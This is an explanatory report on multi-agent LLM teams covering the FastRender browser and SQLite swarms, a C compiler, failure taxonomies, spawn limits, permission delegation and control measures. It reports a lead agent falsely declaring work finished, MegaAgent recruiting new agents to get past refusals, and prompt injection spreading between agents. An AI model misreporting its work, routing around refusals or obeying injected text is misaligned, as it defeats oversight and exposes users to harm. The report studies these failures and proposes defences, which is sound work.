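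The number of agents in FastRender depends on whether one counts the whole project or a single machine. In Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin put the peak at about 2,000 agents, with about 300 on each machine. He and his colleagues had split the browser into several streams of work, such as page styling, and given each stream its own machine and group of agents.

Cursor tried three other designs before this one, which Wilson Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes in detail:

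1. Agents with equal roles claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one agent could edit at a time. They held on to the file too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got through as much work as one to three. They also avoided hard tasks.
2. A planner wrote a plan, a lead agent carried it out with the help of workers, and a judge decided whether to continue. The whole team had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt to new problems.
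3. One lead agent planned and supervised continuously. It had too many duties, and sometimes stopped creating workers, did the work itself or declared the project finished when it wasn't.
4. In the final design, a planner divides the job and can create further planners for parts of it. Workers carry out single tasks without talking to anyone else, and each sends one report to the planner that requested the task.

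The final design is a tree, which removed most of the channels. At first it still had a serial step, in which an "integrator" agent checked and merged everyone's work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for that one agent, creating a bottleneck as in the merging example above, so Cursor removed it. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin says the number of errors stayed small and steady, but recommends a final clean-up before release.

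People and models both influenced the size of the team. People chose the streams and the machines, and planners created tasks and more planners as they worked. The number of tasks also depended on the prompt. Planners told to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, so Cursor asked for 20 to 100.

The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, somewhat slowly. An agent had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, because that part wasn't ready. The agents also used some existing libraries for work that Wilson Lin had wanted them to do themselves. Lin says the agents used trillions of tokens but doesn't give the cost in dollars. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin later judged the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

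### What 68,000 commits produced

The later post also describes a more useful test, in which Cursor had the browser-era swarm and an improved one each rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both used the same models and had the same time limit, and neither had access to the tests Cursor used for grading.

With the Grok 4.5 model, the old swarm made 68,000 commits, or saved changes, in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, but the number of commits was a poor measure of progress. The old swarm also had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits, and different planners had independently set up three packages for SQL, the database language. Cursor paused the run before the end of its second hour of active work. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests.

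Three of the changes dealt directly with coordination. Planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the tree decided the same question. A neutral agent resolved conflicts for the agents involved. When a file grew so large that everyone was editing it, the system blocked further changes until another agent split it up.

After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new swarm later reached 100%. Total cost ranged from $1,339 with Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker to $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Most of the difference came from the workers, which cost $411 in the first case and $9,373 in the second. A large swarm may therefore be affordable if only a few of its agents run on an expensive model.

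This is good evidence that improving coordination can matter more than adding agents or activity. Lin reports no test score for a single agent doing the same job, so the evidence doesn't show that the SQLite task needed a swarm.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic's experiment used far fewer agents. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how, in two weeks of early 2026, 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run.

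The project's agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. In a screenshot from Willison's interview, one group of Cursor's agents had apparently read about 12.9 billion tokens in 46 hours of work on page styling alone.

Carlini set the number of agents himself and used no orchestrator. Each agent chose its next task and claimed it by creating a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second agent choose again. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or improving the documentation.

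Claiming tasks worked for 16 agents in Carlini's system but failed for 20 at Cursor. One likely reason is that Cursor's agents all had to edit the same file, whereas Carlini's system had one file per task, so agents rarely had to wait. The two systems also used different models.

The work divided easily while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 15 of them added nothing. In terms of Amdahl's law, the serial share of the work had risen to nearly 100%.

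Carlini solved this by splitting the job back into many small ones. His program compiled most of Linux with GCC, a compiler known to work, and only a random selection of files with the new one. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those files, and each agent could look for different bugs. Carlini, rather than the agents, noticed the problem and redesigned the test.

The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines. It can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most standard test suites. It still relies on GCC for an early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. More agents would probably not have helped. A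 course at UT Austin presents the run as proof of what agents can do, but not as a reason to make 16 agents the default.

### Would this work without a specification?

The browser, the database and the compiler were unusual projects because people had already worked out in great detail what the software should do. Lin told Willison that he chose a browser partly because it is so well specified. Cursor put the official web standards into the project's files, and agents could compare their pages with reference images. The SQLite team had the SQLite manual. Carlini had test suites and a working compiler to check against. He spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback, because agents with a poor test will solve the wrong problem.

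A specification makes it easier to use many agents. It divides the job in advance, since a web standard already has separate chapters for separate features, and it settles questions that the agents would otherwise have to discuss. Most new products have neither a complete specification nor a reference version. If the users don't yet know what they want, 2,000 agents can't all start at once, and a wrong early decision affects everything built on it. Cursor had this problem even though it had web standards to follow. The first version of its browser had a design that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial instructions.

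The objection limits what these runs prove, but they are still relevant because much programming consists of moving existing software to a new language or framework, where the old program serves as the specification. Cursor reports one such migration on its own product, which changed hundreds of thousands of lines in just over three weeks. The result passed early automatic checks but needed careful human review.

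### Three things called scale

"Scale" can refer to at least three situations, not all of which involve teams like these. The arithmetic at the start of this section applies fully to only one.

- **Workers on one task.** Cursor's agents, Kimi's swarm of up to 300 sub-agents and MacNet's network all have to produce one result. Their contributions must fit together, so the costs of planning, communication and merging apply.
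- **Simulated people in a social model.** A researcher might have 10,000 agents play voters and ask each one about a new tax. They don't need to agree or divide any work, and disagreement may be the very thing the researcher wants to study. What matters is whether they respond as real people would, and adding more agents of the same kind doesn't make them more realistic.
- **Unrelated agents on one platform.** A travel site might serve 10,000 assistants, each booking a trip for a different user. They have no common goal and may compete for the same rooms. Their number indicates how much traffic the site can handle, not how well agents work together.

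MegaAgent's policy test combined two of these. Its ministers were workers, while its citizens played members of the public and also reviewed drafts. The total of 590 agents includes both groups, but simulating several hundred citizens doesn't show that a model can coordinate several hundred workers.

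## Why do generated teams fail?

A generated team can fail in every way a hand-built team can, and also because the model designed it badly. A bad design may exist for only one run, so nobody will have tested it beforehand.

### Fourteen failure modes

Researchers usually classify failures in agent teams with the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They developed it by reading traces, the full logs of what each agent wrote and did. To test whether the categories were clear, three people independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cemri and colleagues used an LLM as the judge for larger numbers of traces. The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable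 Anchor* (2026).

MAST has three groups of failures:

- System design issues make up a little over 40%. Agents disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, or lose the conversation history.
- Inter-agent misalignment makes up about a third. Agents don't ask for clarification, ignore each other's input, or drift away from the task.
- Task verification makes up less than a quarter. Nobody checks the result, or the check misses the error.

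The agreement is high, but 15 traces are few for 14 categories, and some categories probably came up only once or twice, if at all. The shares also measure how often the judge found each problem, not how often that problem caused the failure. For example, an agent can repeat a step in a run that fails for some other reason.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone won't remove all these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that even capable people can fail in a badly structured organisation. On the finance problems from Jwalapuram and colleagues, their hand-built team did far better than the generated ones with GPT-5 but hardly helped GPT-4o, which suggests that the model and the structure both matter.

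### Roles for the wrong job

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested machine-designed teams built with AFlow and AgentDropout. AgentDropout starts with agents that all exchange messages and then removes connections. The researchers used AgentInit to write the roles for AgentDropout. They optimised each team on at most 100 examples from one field, such as law or science, and then tested it on six fields.

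An LLM judge sorted 100 logs of AgentDropout teams into MAST's categories. When teams worked outside their own field, 59.1% of the failures concerned roles or the flow of information between agents. For example, a "Legal Text Extractor" tried to calculate the efficiency of a heat engine, a "Validator" ignored the answer it had received and solved the problem again, and an "Answer Synthesizer" replied "True" to a multiple-choice question.

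That last mistake was the most damaging. A team built for true-or-false questions scored 72.5% in its own field but 0.6% on law and 0.1% on science.

Most other teams did better than the paper suggests. Its main example of a decline is the law team, which scored 63.5% on law and averaged 55.8% on the other five fields. But those fields have different tests, and the teams built for them averaged only 56.3%. The law team was about half a point behind these specialists, which is too small a gap to call a failure to generalise.

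In another test, the researchers replaced either a team's connections or its roles with those from other fields. Replacing the connections lowered accuracy by about one point on average, and replacing the roles lowered it by 13. The true-or-false team probably accounts for much of the 13-point drop. On law, the other four teams from outside the field averaged about 60%, three points below law's own team.

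Jwalapuram and colleagues had found no benefit from expert roles compared with general assistants. Together, these results suggest that a generated role adds little to what the model would do anyway, even when it is suitable, and can ruin the answer when it isn't.

### Right answers from a broken team

A team can also ignore its design and still succeed. The law team scored 41.8% on science, more than the science team's 38.9%. To see whether its agents were doing their assigned jobs, So and colleagues calculated a "role alignment" for each agent:

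R = S₁ × (1 − S₂)

S₁ is the similarity between the agent's output and its role description, and S₂ is the average similarity between its output and the other agents' outputs. An agent scores well if it does its own job and adds something the others didn't. The law team's role alignment on science problems was 22% of its value on law problems. The model apparently solved the science problems despite the legal roles.

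The study calls this illusory coordination. If it is common, a good test score doesn't show that the team's design works, and the design may fail on a task that the model can't solve alone.

However, the correlation between role alignment and accuracy was close to zero in all six fields, between −0.10 and 0.11. Accuracy may fail to reveal broken teamwork, as So and colleagues argue, or role alignment may measure something unimportant. An agent that confirms another agent's correct answer lowers its own role alignment score, even if confirming answers is its job.

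### Missing agents, vague briefs and impossible plans

Roles can also be missing or duplicated. MegaAgent told a minister to work with a colleague who did not exist, and Cursor's planners set up three packages for the same job. SwarmBench tests role creation in a treasure hunt, where the orchestrator has to create sub-agents with two different roles to explore an unknown map, find keys and open chests. Gao and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 10.3, and that four of the ten orchestrators scored below 2. The task was hard even for models that did well elsewhere, but the scores don't show whether the orchestrators created the wrong agents or the agents explored badly.

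Vague instructions cause different problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends MAST to agents that each hold private information. Its list of failures includes capabilities the team never discovers, delegated work it never integrates, and scope distortion, which the paper treats as a sharper version of disobeying the task. The zodiac search had scope distortion, because the definition of a hand changed from one brief to the next. The paper also covers agents that work for different people, so not all of its categories apply to a team with one user. But a sub-agent with its own context window has the same basic difficulty, since it can't look up what the orchestrator meant.

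The tools may not suit the job either, as with the sub-agent that searched for Greenland's old population figure without access to old pages. That sub-agent could ask for another tool, but most generated agents can't.

Finally, the plan may be impossible to carry out. MegaAgent's ministers had to pass documents in a circle with no end point. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that, in a study of 10,000 agent runs, a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. A bad plan may be even worse for a team, because a single agent can see the whole plan and depart from it, while a sub-agent usually sees only its own part and can't tell that the rest makes no sense.

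### How errors compound

Even a sound plan can fail if it has many steps. Suppose a task has k steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability

P = p^k

With 20 steps that each work 95% of the time, the team finishes correctly only 36% of the time.

Now add a checker that catches a share c of the errors, and suppose the team fixes every error it catches. A step then goes wrong only if the agent makes an error and the checker misses it, so

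P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^k

| Steps | p = 90%, no checker | p = 95%, no checker | p = 95%, c = 50% | p = 95%, c = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 28% | 61% |

A checker that catches 80% of errors has the same effect as raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99%. It also has to accept correct work. If it rejects 5% of correct steps, a flawless 20-step run has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and each false alarm uses extra time and tokens. In one extreme case, AgentVerse rejected its own drafts for ten rounds.

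The formula applies only if one error ruins the result. If 100 sub-agents each fill in one row of a table and five get it wrong, the user still has 95 correct rows, provided the team combines them properly.

### When one model writes, works and checks

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but they aren't when the same model writes the plan, carries it out and checks the result. This dependence changes the formula's answer in two opposite ways.

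For the chain of steps, p^k is usually too pessimistic because errors tend to cluster in the tasks that a model finds hard. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time on nine tasks out of ten, and 59% of the time on the tenth. The average is still 95%, but the team completes about 74% of its 20-step tasks instead of the 36% given by p^k. It fails almost all of the hard tasks but completes about 82% of the others.

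The formula is too optimistic about the checker. Say a user asks for last quarter's sales, meaning the company's financial quarter. Each agent follows the text it is given, but the orchestrator writes the calendar quarter into the brief, a sub-agent correctly adds up the sales for the wrong months, and the checker confirms that the total matches the brief.

The table shows how much this could matter, again assuming 20 steps and a 5% error rate per step. The last column also assumes that 40% of errors are shared misreadings that no checker based on the same model catches, and that each checker catches 80% of the other errors. The 40% and 80% figures are invented.

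| Checkers | All errors independent | Two-fifths shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| One | 82% | 59% |
| Two | 96% | 65% |

A second checker is almost useless if it misses the same errors as the first, and voting has the same limit. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes using redundancy and consensus to make systems reliable. If errors are independent, a majority of five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if all the agents share a misreading in 2% of cases, the error rate can't fall below 2%, however many agents vote.

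How often agents share errors in practice is much less certain. DyLAN's agents usually agreed at once, but that may be because they were all correct. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes individual failures among agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident estimate without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In another, agents that criticised each other suppressed a correct minority view. These cases show that extra agents can pass on or even strengthen an error, but not how often this happens. A direct test would collect a model's mistakes and compare how many are accepted by a second copy of that model and by a different model.

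### Does a hierarchy contain a faulty agent?

The damage from one faulty agent depends on its position. In a chain, every later agent builds on the error unless someone catches it, a risk that *The Ineliminable Anchor* also describes. In a group where everyone talks to everyone, any member can catch the error, but the faulty agent can also persuade the others. In AgentVerse, for example, agents gave up correct answers after wrong criticism.

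A tree limits the damage by keeping branches apart. Take a team with one orchestrator, three admins and nine workers. A faulty worker spoils a ninth of the work, a faulty admin a third, and a faulty orchestrator all of it. If each of the 13 agents is equally likely to be the faulty one, the expected share of spoiled work is

(9/13 × 1/9) + (3/13 × 1/3) + (1/13 × 1) = 3/13

or about 23%. In general, the expected share in an even tree is the number of levels divided by the number of agents. For a tree of 601 agents in three levels, it is only 0.5%. An admin who checks the workers' results can lower this further, which fits the lower error amplification that Kim and colleagues measured in centralised teams.

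But the calculation assumes that a fault is equally likely anywhere. In a generated team, the orchestrator also decides what every other agent does, so if it omits a role, divides the task badly or misreads the request, it spoils the work of all the agents below it. Hierarchy protects well against one incompetent worker but offers almost no protection against a bad design, which is the extra risk of generating a team.

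The calculation also assumes that branches don't affect each other. This is reasonable for 100 separate searches but wrong for a software project, where one faulty file can stop the whole program from running.

### Which agent was at fault?

Failure attribution is the task of identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. The standard dataset, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs. People marked one responsible agent and one decisive step in each. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 126 of the runs come from CaptainAgent, a system that assembles its teams during a task, and 58 from the hand-built Magentic-One.

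The Who&When paper tested three ways of having a model find the error. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly decide which half contained the error. At best, it named the right agent in just over half of the runs and the right step in about one in seven.

Later methods improved on this:

- *AgenTracer*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports accuracy generally below 10% for the best reasoning models. Its developers replayed failed runs with changes and inserted errors into other runs, to produce examples with known causes. They then trained a small model on the examples. On Who&When, it beat much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18%.
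- Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, had a model first find the part of the log that contains the failure and then look for the exact step. This improved step-level accuracy on Who&When by up to 24.27%.

Both gains come from the most favourable comparison, and the starting scores were so low that the methods could still miss the decisive step in most runs.

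The labels are also debatable, because a failure can have several reasonable explanations. In the crime-rate search, one could blame the orchestrator for leaving out the rates. One could also blame the designer if the system had no way to ask for help, and the sub-agent if it guessed. A dataset with only one correct answer per failure treats the other explanations as wrong.

*Who&When Pro*, presented at ICML 2026, avoids this problem by creating its own failures. It exactly replays the first part of a successful run and then inserts an error, so the cause is known. The dataset has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset for training and testing, it covers 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error, and keeps only errors that turned a success into a failure.

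This is a better test of whether a method can find a known error, but it probably leaves out the failures specific to generated teams. Every run in the dataset succeeded before an error was inserted, so its team was good enough for the task. Unlike an inserted error, a missing specialist is a problem from before the first step, so it has no starting point within the run.

### Why is a changing team harder to diagnose?

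Developers can collect evidence about a fixed team's faults over many runs because its agents stay the same. If the tester misses errors in 30 of 100 failed runs, they know which prompt to rewrite. In a generated team, the tester may have a different name, instructions and tools each time, or may not exist. An agent that appears in 5% of runs provides only ten examples after 200 runs, and the wording of its role probably differs in all ten.

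Repeating a failed task may not show why it failed, because the orchestrator can create a different team. If the second attempt succeeds, the developers don't know whether the first team was badly designed or just unlucky. Most diagnostic methods also use only the log. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) points out that they ignore the team's communication structure, meaning which agents can talk to each other. That may matter little if the structure is always the same, but in a generated team the structure itself could be the fault.

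### How do you test a team that doesn't exist yet?

People can test a fixed team role by role. For example, they can give MetaGPT's QA Engineer 100 faulty programs, count how many faults it finds, and repeat the test after every change to its prompt. These tests remove many possible causes of failure before the team runs, but they don't prove that the roles work together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites research on accidents in which every component worked as designed and the interaction between them caused the failure.

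Developers can test the permanent parts of a system that generates teams, such as the orchestrator's prompt and the tools, but they can test only a sample of the teams it could generate. Sampling has three practical problems.

Testing can miss rare failures. If 100 test runs all succeed, the real failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. A role that the orchestrator creates in 2% of runs has a 13% chance of never appearing in those 100 runs.

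Measuring a success rate of around 70% to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 runs. Those runs would cost about $250 at AOrchestra's average of $0.79 per GAIA question, but more than $400,000 at the $1,339 of Cursor's cheapest SQLite run. Researchers will therefore probably never measure the failure rates of the largest swarms this precisely.

Results may not carry over to other tasks. The true-or-false team would have passed any number of tests in its own field. When So and colleagues optimised a team on a mixture of all six fields, they got better results without using more examples. With AgentDropout, this team averaged 56.8%, compared with 57.5% for the six specialists in their own fields. The same mixture of tasks would also make a sensible test set.

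With a given number of runs, it is better to draft several teams for each task and run each team several times, as MetaAgent-X did in training. If one team fails every time and the others succeed, the design is probably at fault. If every team fails occasionally, the agents are unreliable. Testers could also remove one agent at a time and see whether the result changes. Jwalapuram and colleagues call agents that cost money without affecting the decision "expensive witnesses", and argue that researchers should measure how much influence each role has.

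### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

*The Ineliminable Anchor* matches MAST's groups of failures to places where people can put checks: the instructions for each agent, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for finishing. Checks in all three places are useful for generated teams, but the evidence is uneven.

The easiest way to improve the instructions is to use role templates that people have already tested. The model then decides how many agents it needs and fills in the details, but doesn't invent the jobs. The hand-built finance team worked like this, and its 96.5% with GPT-5 is the strongest result in favour of templates, although its builders knew the task in advance. Templates don't cover jobs that nobody foresaw, and handling those jobs is the main reason to generate a team.

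Many faults in a plan don't need a language model to find them. An ordinary program can check that:

- every step has an agent, and every agent named in the plan exists
- each agent has the tools its step requires
- an earlier step or the user supplies every input
- the steps don't form a circle

These checks take a fraction of a second and would have caught MegaAgent's missing minister and its circular handovers. They don't show whether a role is useful or whether the plan answers the user's question. *CatchBench* (2026) distinguishes between catching failures before, during and after a run, and notes that work such as *Who&When Pro* covers only failures caught afterwards. Checks on the plan catch failures before a run, when they are easiest to fix, and deserve more research.

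The best check on the finished work is one that doesn't share the team's mistakes, such as running a program against tests that people wrote. Carlini's compiler and Cursor's database both relied on such tests. If none exist, a verifier that uses a different model and reads the user's original request as well as the orchestrator's brief should catch more shared misreadings. This follows from the arithmetic above, but none of the results here measures the benefit. Different models also learn from much of the same text, so their errors won't be fully independent.

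Logs can also make a one-off team repeatable, but the system has to save every agent's prompt, tools, model and context, and the order of events. Zhang provides a standard format for recording when an orchestrator creates agents, delegates, combines results and stops, and a program that checks whether a log follows the format. The TraceElephant dataset records the context each agent saw at every step, which investigators need to tell whether an agent was given poor instructions or did its work badly.

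With such a record, developers can rerun the same team with one brief changed and see whether the failure disappears. *AgenTracer* and *Who&When Pro* both depend on replaying runs, so the method is practical, at least in test environments. Elsewhere, an exact replay may be impossible because websites change, providers replace their models, and a team that has sent 200 emails can't send them again to find out which agent got the address wrong.

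## How can people keep control of agents that create other agents?

In a hand-built team, people decide beforehand how many agents will run, what each may do and how to stop them. When agents create other agents, a model makes some of these decisions during the task. People then have to build the limits into the program that runs the agents, because that program can block an action, while a prompt only influences what the model attempts.

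### How many agents can one request create?

A model may create too many agents because it overestimates how big the job is, or because a loop never reaches its stopping condition. The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit that the model can't change.

OpenClaw sets three limits on each group of sub-agents in a Swarm. By default, 32 can run at once, 50 can be live at once, and the group can create 200 over its lifetime. Extra sub-agents wait in a queue when 32 are running, but OpenClaw rejects any that would exceed the other two limits. Only the lifetime limit prevents endless spawning, because a group could stay below 50 forever if old agents finished as new ones started. The documentation describes the lifetime limit as a last resort and advises users to limit every loop as well.

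OpenClaw's defaults were stricter in July 2026. Swarm was off, up to eight sub-agents could run at once, and sub-agents couldn't create their own. Swarm is now on by default, but users still have to switch on the scripting mode it normally uses separately.

Swarm's limits are based on a single level of sub-agents. Outside a Swarm, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* allows five levels by default, with up to five active children per agent. The table shows the number of sub-agents in the worst case, a full tree in which every agent above the lowest level has the same number of children.

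| Children per agent | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (default) | 5 | 30 | 155 | 3,905 |
| 20 (highest setting) | 20 | 420 | 8,420 | 3,368,420 |

Creating 3,905 sub-agents would cost about $20 at half a cent each, roughly the rate in MegaAgent's policy run, or about $1,300 at 34 cents each, as in AOrchestra's zodiac search. Reaching that number is unlikely, because every agent would have to create as many others as it could. But the total could also go higher, because the limit of five applies only to active children, and a parent can create another as soon as one finishes.

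OpenClaw also allows at most eight ordinary sub-agents to run at once. The page on nested sub-agents describes this limit as global, which would restrict a large tree. According to the current Swarm page, the limit applies separately to each parent's children. If so, it never takes effect under the default settings, because no parent can have more than five children.

A limit also depends on an accurate count. If OpenClaw can't confirm that a sub-agent is still running, it stops counting that sub-agent after two hours or more, even if it has no record that the sub-agent finished. An uncounted agent could keep working while its parent creates a replacement. OpenClaw also blocks new sub-agents when 50 results are stuck waiting for delivery, until someone retries or dismisses enough of them.

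A shared budget would be harder to exceed by accident. Suppose the user gives the main agent ten million tokens, and each agent can only pass on part of what it has left. The whole tree then can't use more than that, whatever its shape. This limits token use directly, whereas a limit on the number of agents counts an agent that writes a one-page summary the same as one that programs for a week.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a minimum level of complexity for delegating a task. Below it, an agent does a short, low-risk task itself, because arranging and checking the delegation would take more effort than the task is worth. The paper also proposes waiting periods or rising fees when a task keeps passing from one agent to another. Both ideas seem sensible, but the paper includes no experiments.

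### Should a sub-agent inherit its parent's permissions?

Suppose an assistant can read its user's email, send messages and make payments. It creates a sub-agent to find the date of a reservation. If the sub-agent inherits all these permissions, a mistake or a malicious email could cause it to make a payment, even though the job only required reading email.

The risk grows with the number of agents that hold a permission. Say each agent has a 0.1% chance of misusing its permission to pay, independently of the others. If all 600 agents in a team can make payments, the chance of at least one misuse is

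1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45%

If only three of them can make payments, the chance is about 0.3%. The 0.1% is invented, and agents that run on the same model don't fail independently, but a team can be large without every member having access to the money.

The standard countermeasure is least privilege, an old principle in computer security. Each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its job. Tomašev and colleagues apply this at every hand-off. If P is the set of things an agent may do, then

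P(sub-agent) ⊆ P(parent)

The sub-agent can't have a permission that its parent lacks, and it should have only the permissions its task requires. Restrictions can apply to whole tools or to specific operations and data. In the reservation example, the sub-agent could be allowed to search messages from one hotel, but not to read the rest of the inbox or reply.

To enforce this, Tomašev and colleagues propose a "delegation capability token", a credential with conditions attached. In one of their examples, the token lets an agent read a single Google Drive folder and do nothing else. Each agent that passes the token on can add conditions. The system that checks the token enforces them, so safety doesn't depend on the orchestrator writing a careful brief. The token would fill a gap in MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, which they say has no built-in way to restrict a caller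 to part of what a tool can do.

For high-risk work such as healthcare, they would go further and give an agent access only when it needs it and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. They also suggest requiring separate permission to grant permissions, since an agent can be good at a job without being able to judge which other agents to trust.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds limits on amount and time. In its example, a user, Alice, lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The authority then expires automatically, and Alice can revoke it earlier.

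But narrowing each permission doesn't limit the total. Suppose Alice's agent can trade up to $50,000, and it creates 20 sub-agents that can each trade up to $5,000. Together they could trade $100,000. The system needs a shared counter that subtracts each trade from the original $50,000.

Organisations already have rules about who may access what, and few will want to rewrite them for agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes adding chains of delegation on top of existing rules, with access narrowing along each chain. It supports the design with formal proofs and an empirical evaluation. Proofs can show that the rules are consistent, but not that an orchestrator chose the right permissions for a task.

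OpenClaw follows some of these ideas. Sub-agents inherit their parent's tool restrictions, and according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, by default they don't get tools for sending messages or managing other sessions. Agents at the deepest level can't create others. Stored credentials are a weak point because every agent can fall back on the shared ones, and OpenClaw has no setting to prevent this. The separation between agents therefore depends heavily on which tools each one has.

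Tight permissions can also stop an agent from doing its job, as with the sub-agent that couldn't find Greenland's population until it received another tool. This suggests giving sub-agents few permissions at first and letting them ask for more. The parent can then grant any permission it has, and a person can decide on the other requests.

### What should happen when an agent refuses?

Developers train models to refuse some requests, but the MegaAgent paper lists refusals among common failures, along with unfinished checklists and repeated work. If an agent keeps returning messages such as "Sorry, I can't help with that," its admin agent tries to recruit other agents to finish the task.

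There is a good reason for this, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. A team writing a national drug policy shouldn't have to stop because one agent mistakes a question about overdoses for a request for drugs. But MegaAgent handles justified refusals in the same way, and it needs only one agent to accept the task. If each agent refuses with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k agents accepts is

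1 − r^k

If each agent independently refuses a harmful task 90% of the time, the chance that at least one accepts it rises from 10% with one agent to 41% with five and 65% with ten. If the first agent refuses and another accepts, the refusal has only delayed the task.

Independence is a strong assumption, since copies of a model often respond the same way to the same words. However, an admin agent writes a new prompt for each recruit, and different wording can change the response. The recruit may also see less of the context. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a harmful purpose can be hard to detect in a single sub-task and may only become clear once someone combines the results. Wang and colleagues don't report how often agents refused or how often a replacement accepted, so the size of the effect in MegaAgent is unknown.

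The alternative is a rule that reports refusals upward:

1. The agent states which part of the task it refuses and why.
2. The program stops the parent from giving the same sub-task to another agent.
3. The parent passes the report up to a person, or to a reviewer outside the team.
4. The reviewer cancels the sub-task, changes it or approves it, and the system records the decision.

With this rule, the chance that agents accept the harmful task without review stays at 10% however many agents the team has. For the rule to work, the program would also have to recognise the same sub-task when it is reworded, which is difficult.

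The rule takes up people's time. If 1% of 590 agents refuse a harmless job, someone has to read about six reports, and at 10% the number rises to 59. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without thinking. They suggest letting a system automatically reassign a failed sub-task if its effects are reversible, but requiring it to stop or ask a person if they are serious and permanent. The same distinction could help with refusals, but writing a harmful text would count as reversible because the file can be deleted. A refusal on safety grounds should therefore reach a reviewer even when the action is easy to undo.

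Systems would also need to recognise refusals as a separate kind of result. OpenClaw records each sub-agent in a Swarm as done, failed, killed or timed out. A sub-agent that refused would presumably count as done, with the refusal as its answer, and a script might treat this as a poor answer and try again. Adding a fifth status, "refused", would be a small change. Researchers could test the whole rule by giving a generated team tasks that its model usually refuses, and comparing how often the team completes them with and without the rule.

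### Can hostile text spread through a team?

Agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers. A model receives this material as text, just like its instructions, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for a command. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

In a team, one agent may read hostile text and another may cause the damage. A sub-agent can repeat the text in its report, and the orchestrator may treat it as the sub-agent's own finding and include it in other agents' briefs. Tomašev and colleagues list "agentic viruses" among the threats to chains of agents. These are prompts that make an agent do something harmful and also reproduce the prompt for others to read.

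The arrangement of the team affects how far such text spreads. Suppose a team has one orchestrator and 100 workers, one worker has picked up hostile text, and each agent that reads it has a 10% chance of following it and passing it on. If everyone reads everyone's messages, the text affects ten more agents on average in the first round alone. If workers communicate only with the orchestrator, the text can reach other workers only if the orchestrator passes it on, and the average is about 1.1. Training the agents to follow the text only 5% of the time would cut these averages to 5 and 0.3.

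The average for the tree doesn't show how uneven the risk is. The text stops at the orchestrator nine times out of ten, but otherwise it affects about ten other workers. The orchestrator therefore needs the most protection.

Several precautions can reduce the risk:

- The agents that read material from strangers shouldn't have permission to send messages or spend money. This limits the damage even if the attack works.
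- Reports can have a strict format. A field that accepts only a date or a number can't carry an instruction, although OpenClaw's format for reviews also includes free text, which can.
- The program can mark which parts of a report come from outside sources, so that the orchestrator doesn't mistake them for another agent's conclusions.
- A separate program can filter incoming tasks for hostile instructions, as Tomašev and colleagues propose.
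- The orchestrator can run on a different model from the workers, since a text that misleads one model may not mislead another.

None of these gives complete protection, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. They don't measure how quickly hostile text spreads or how much each layer helps. The closest real-world figures come from a July 2026 incident in which AI agents changed each other's behaviour by exchanging messages that no outside attacker had written.

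### What did 1,200 supposedly isolated agents do?

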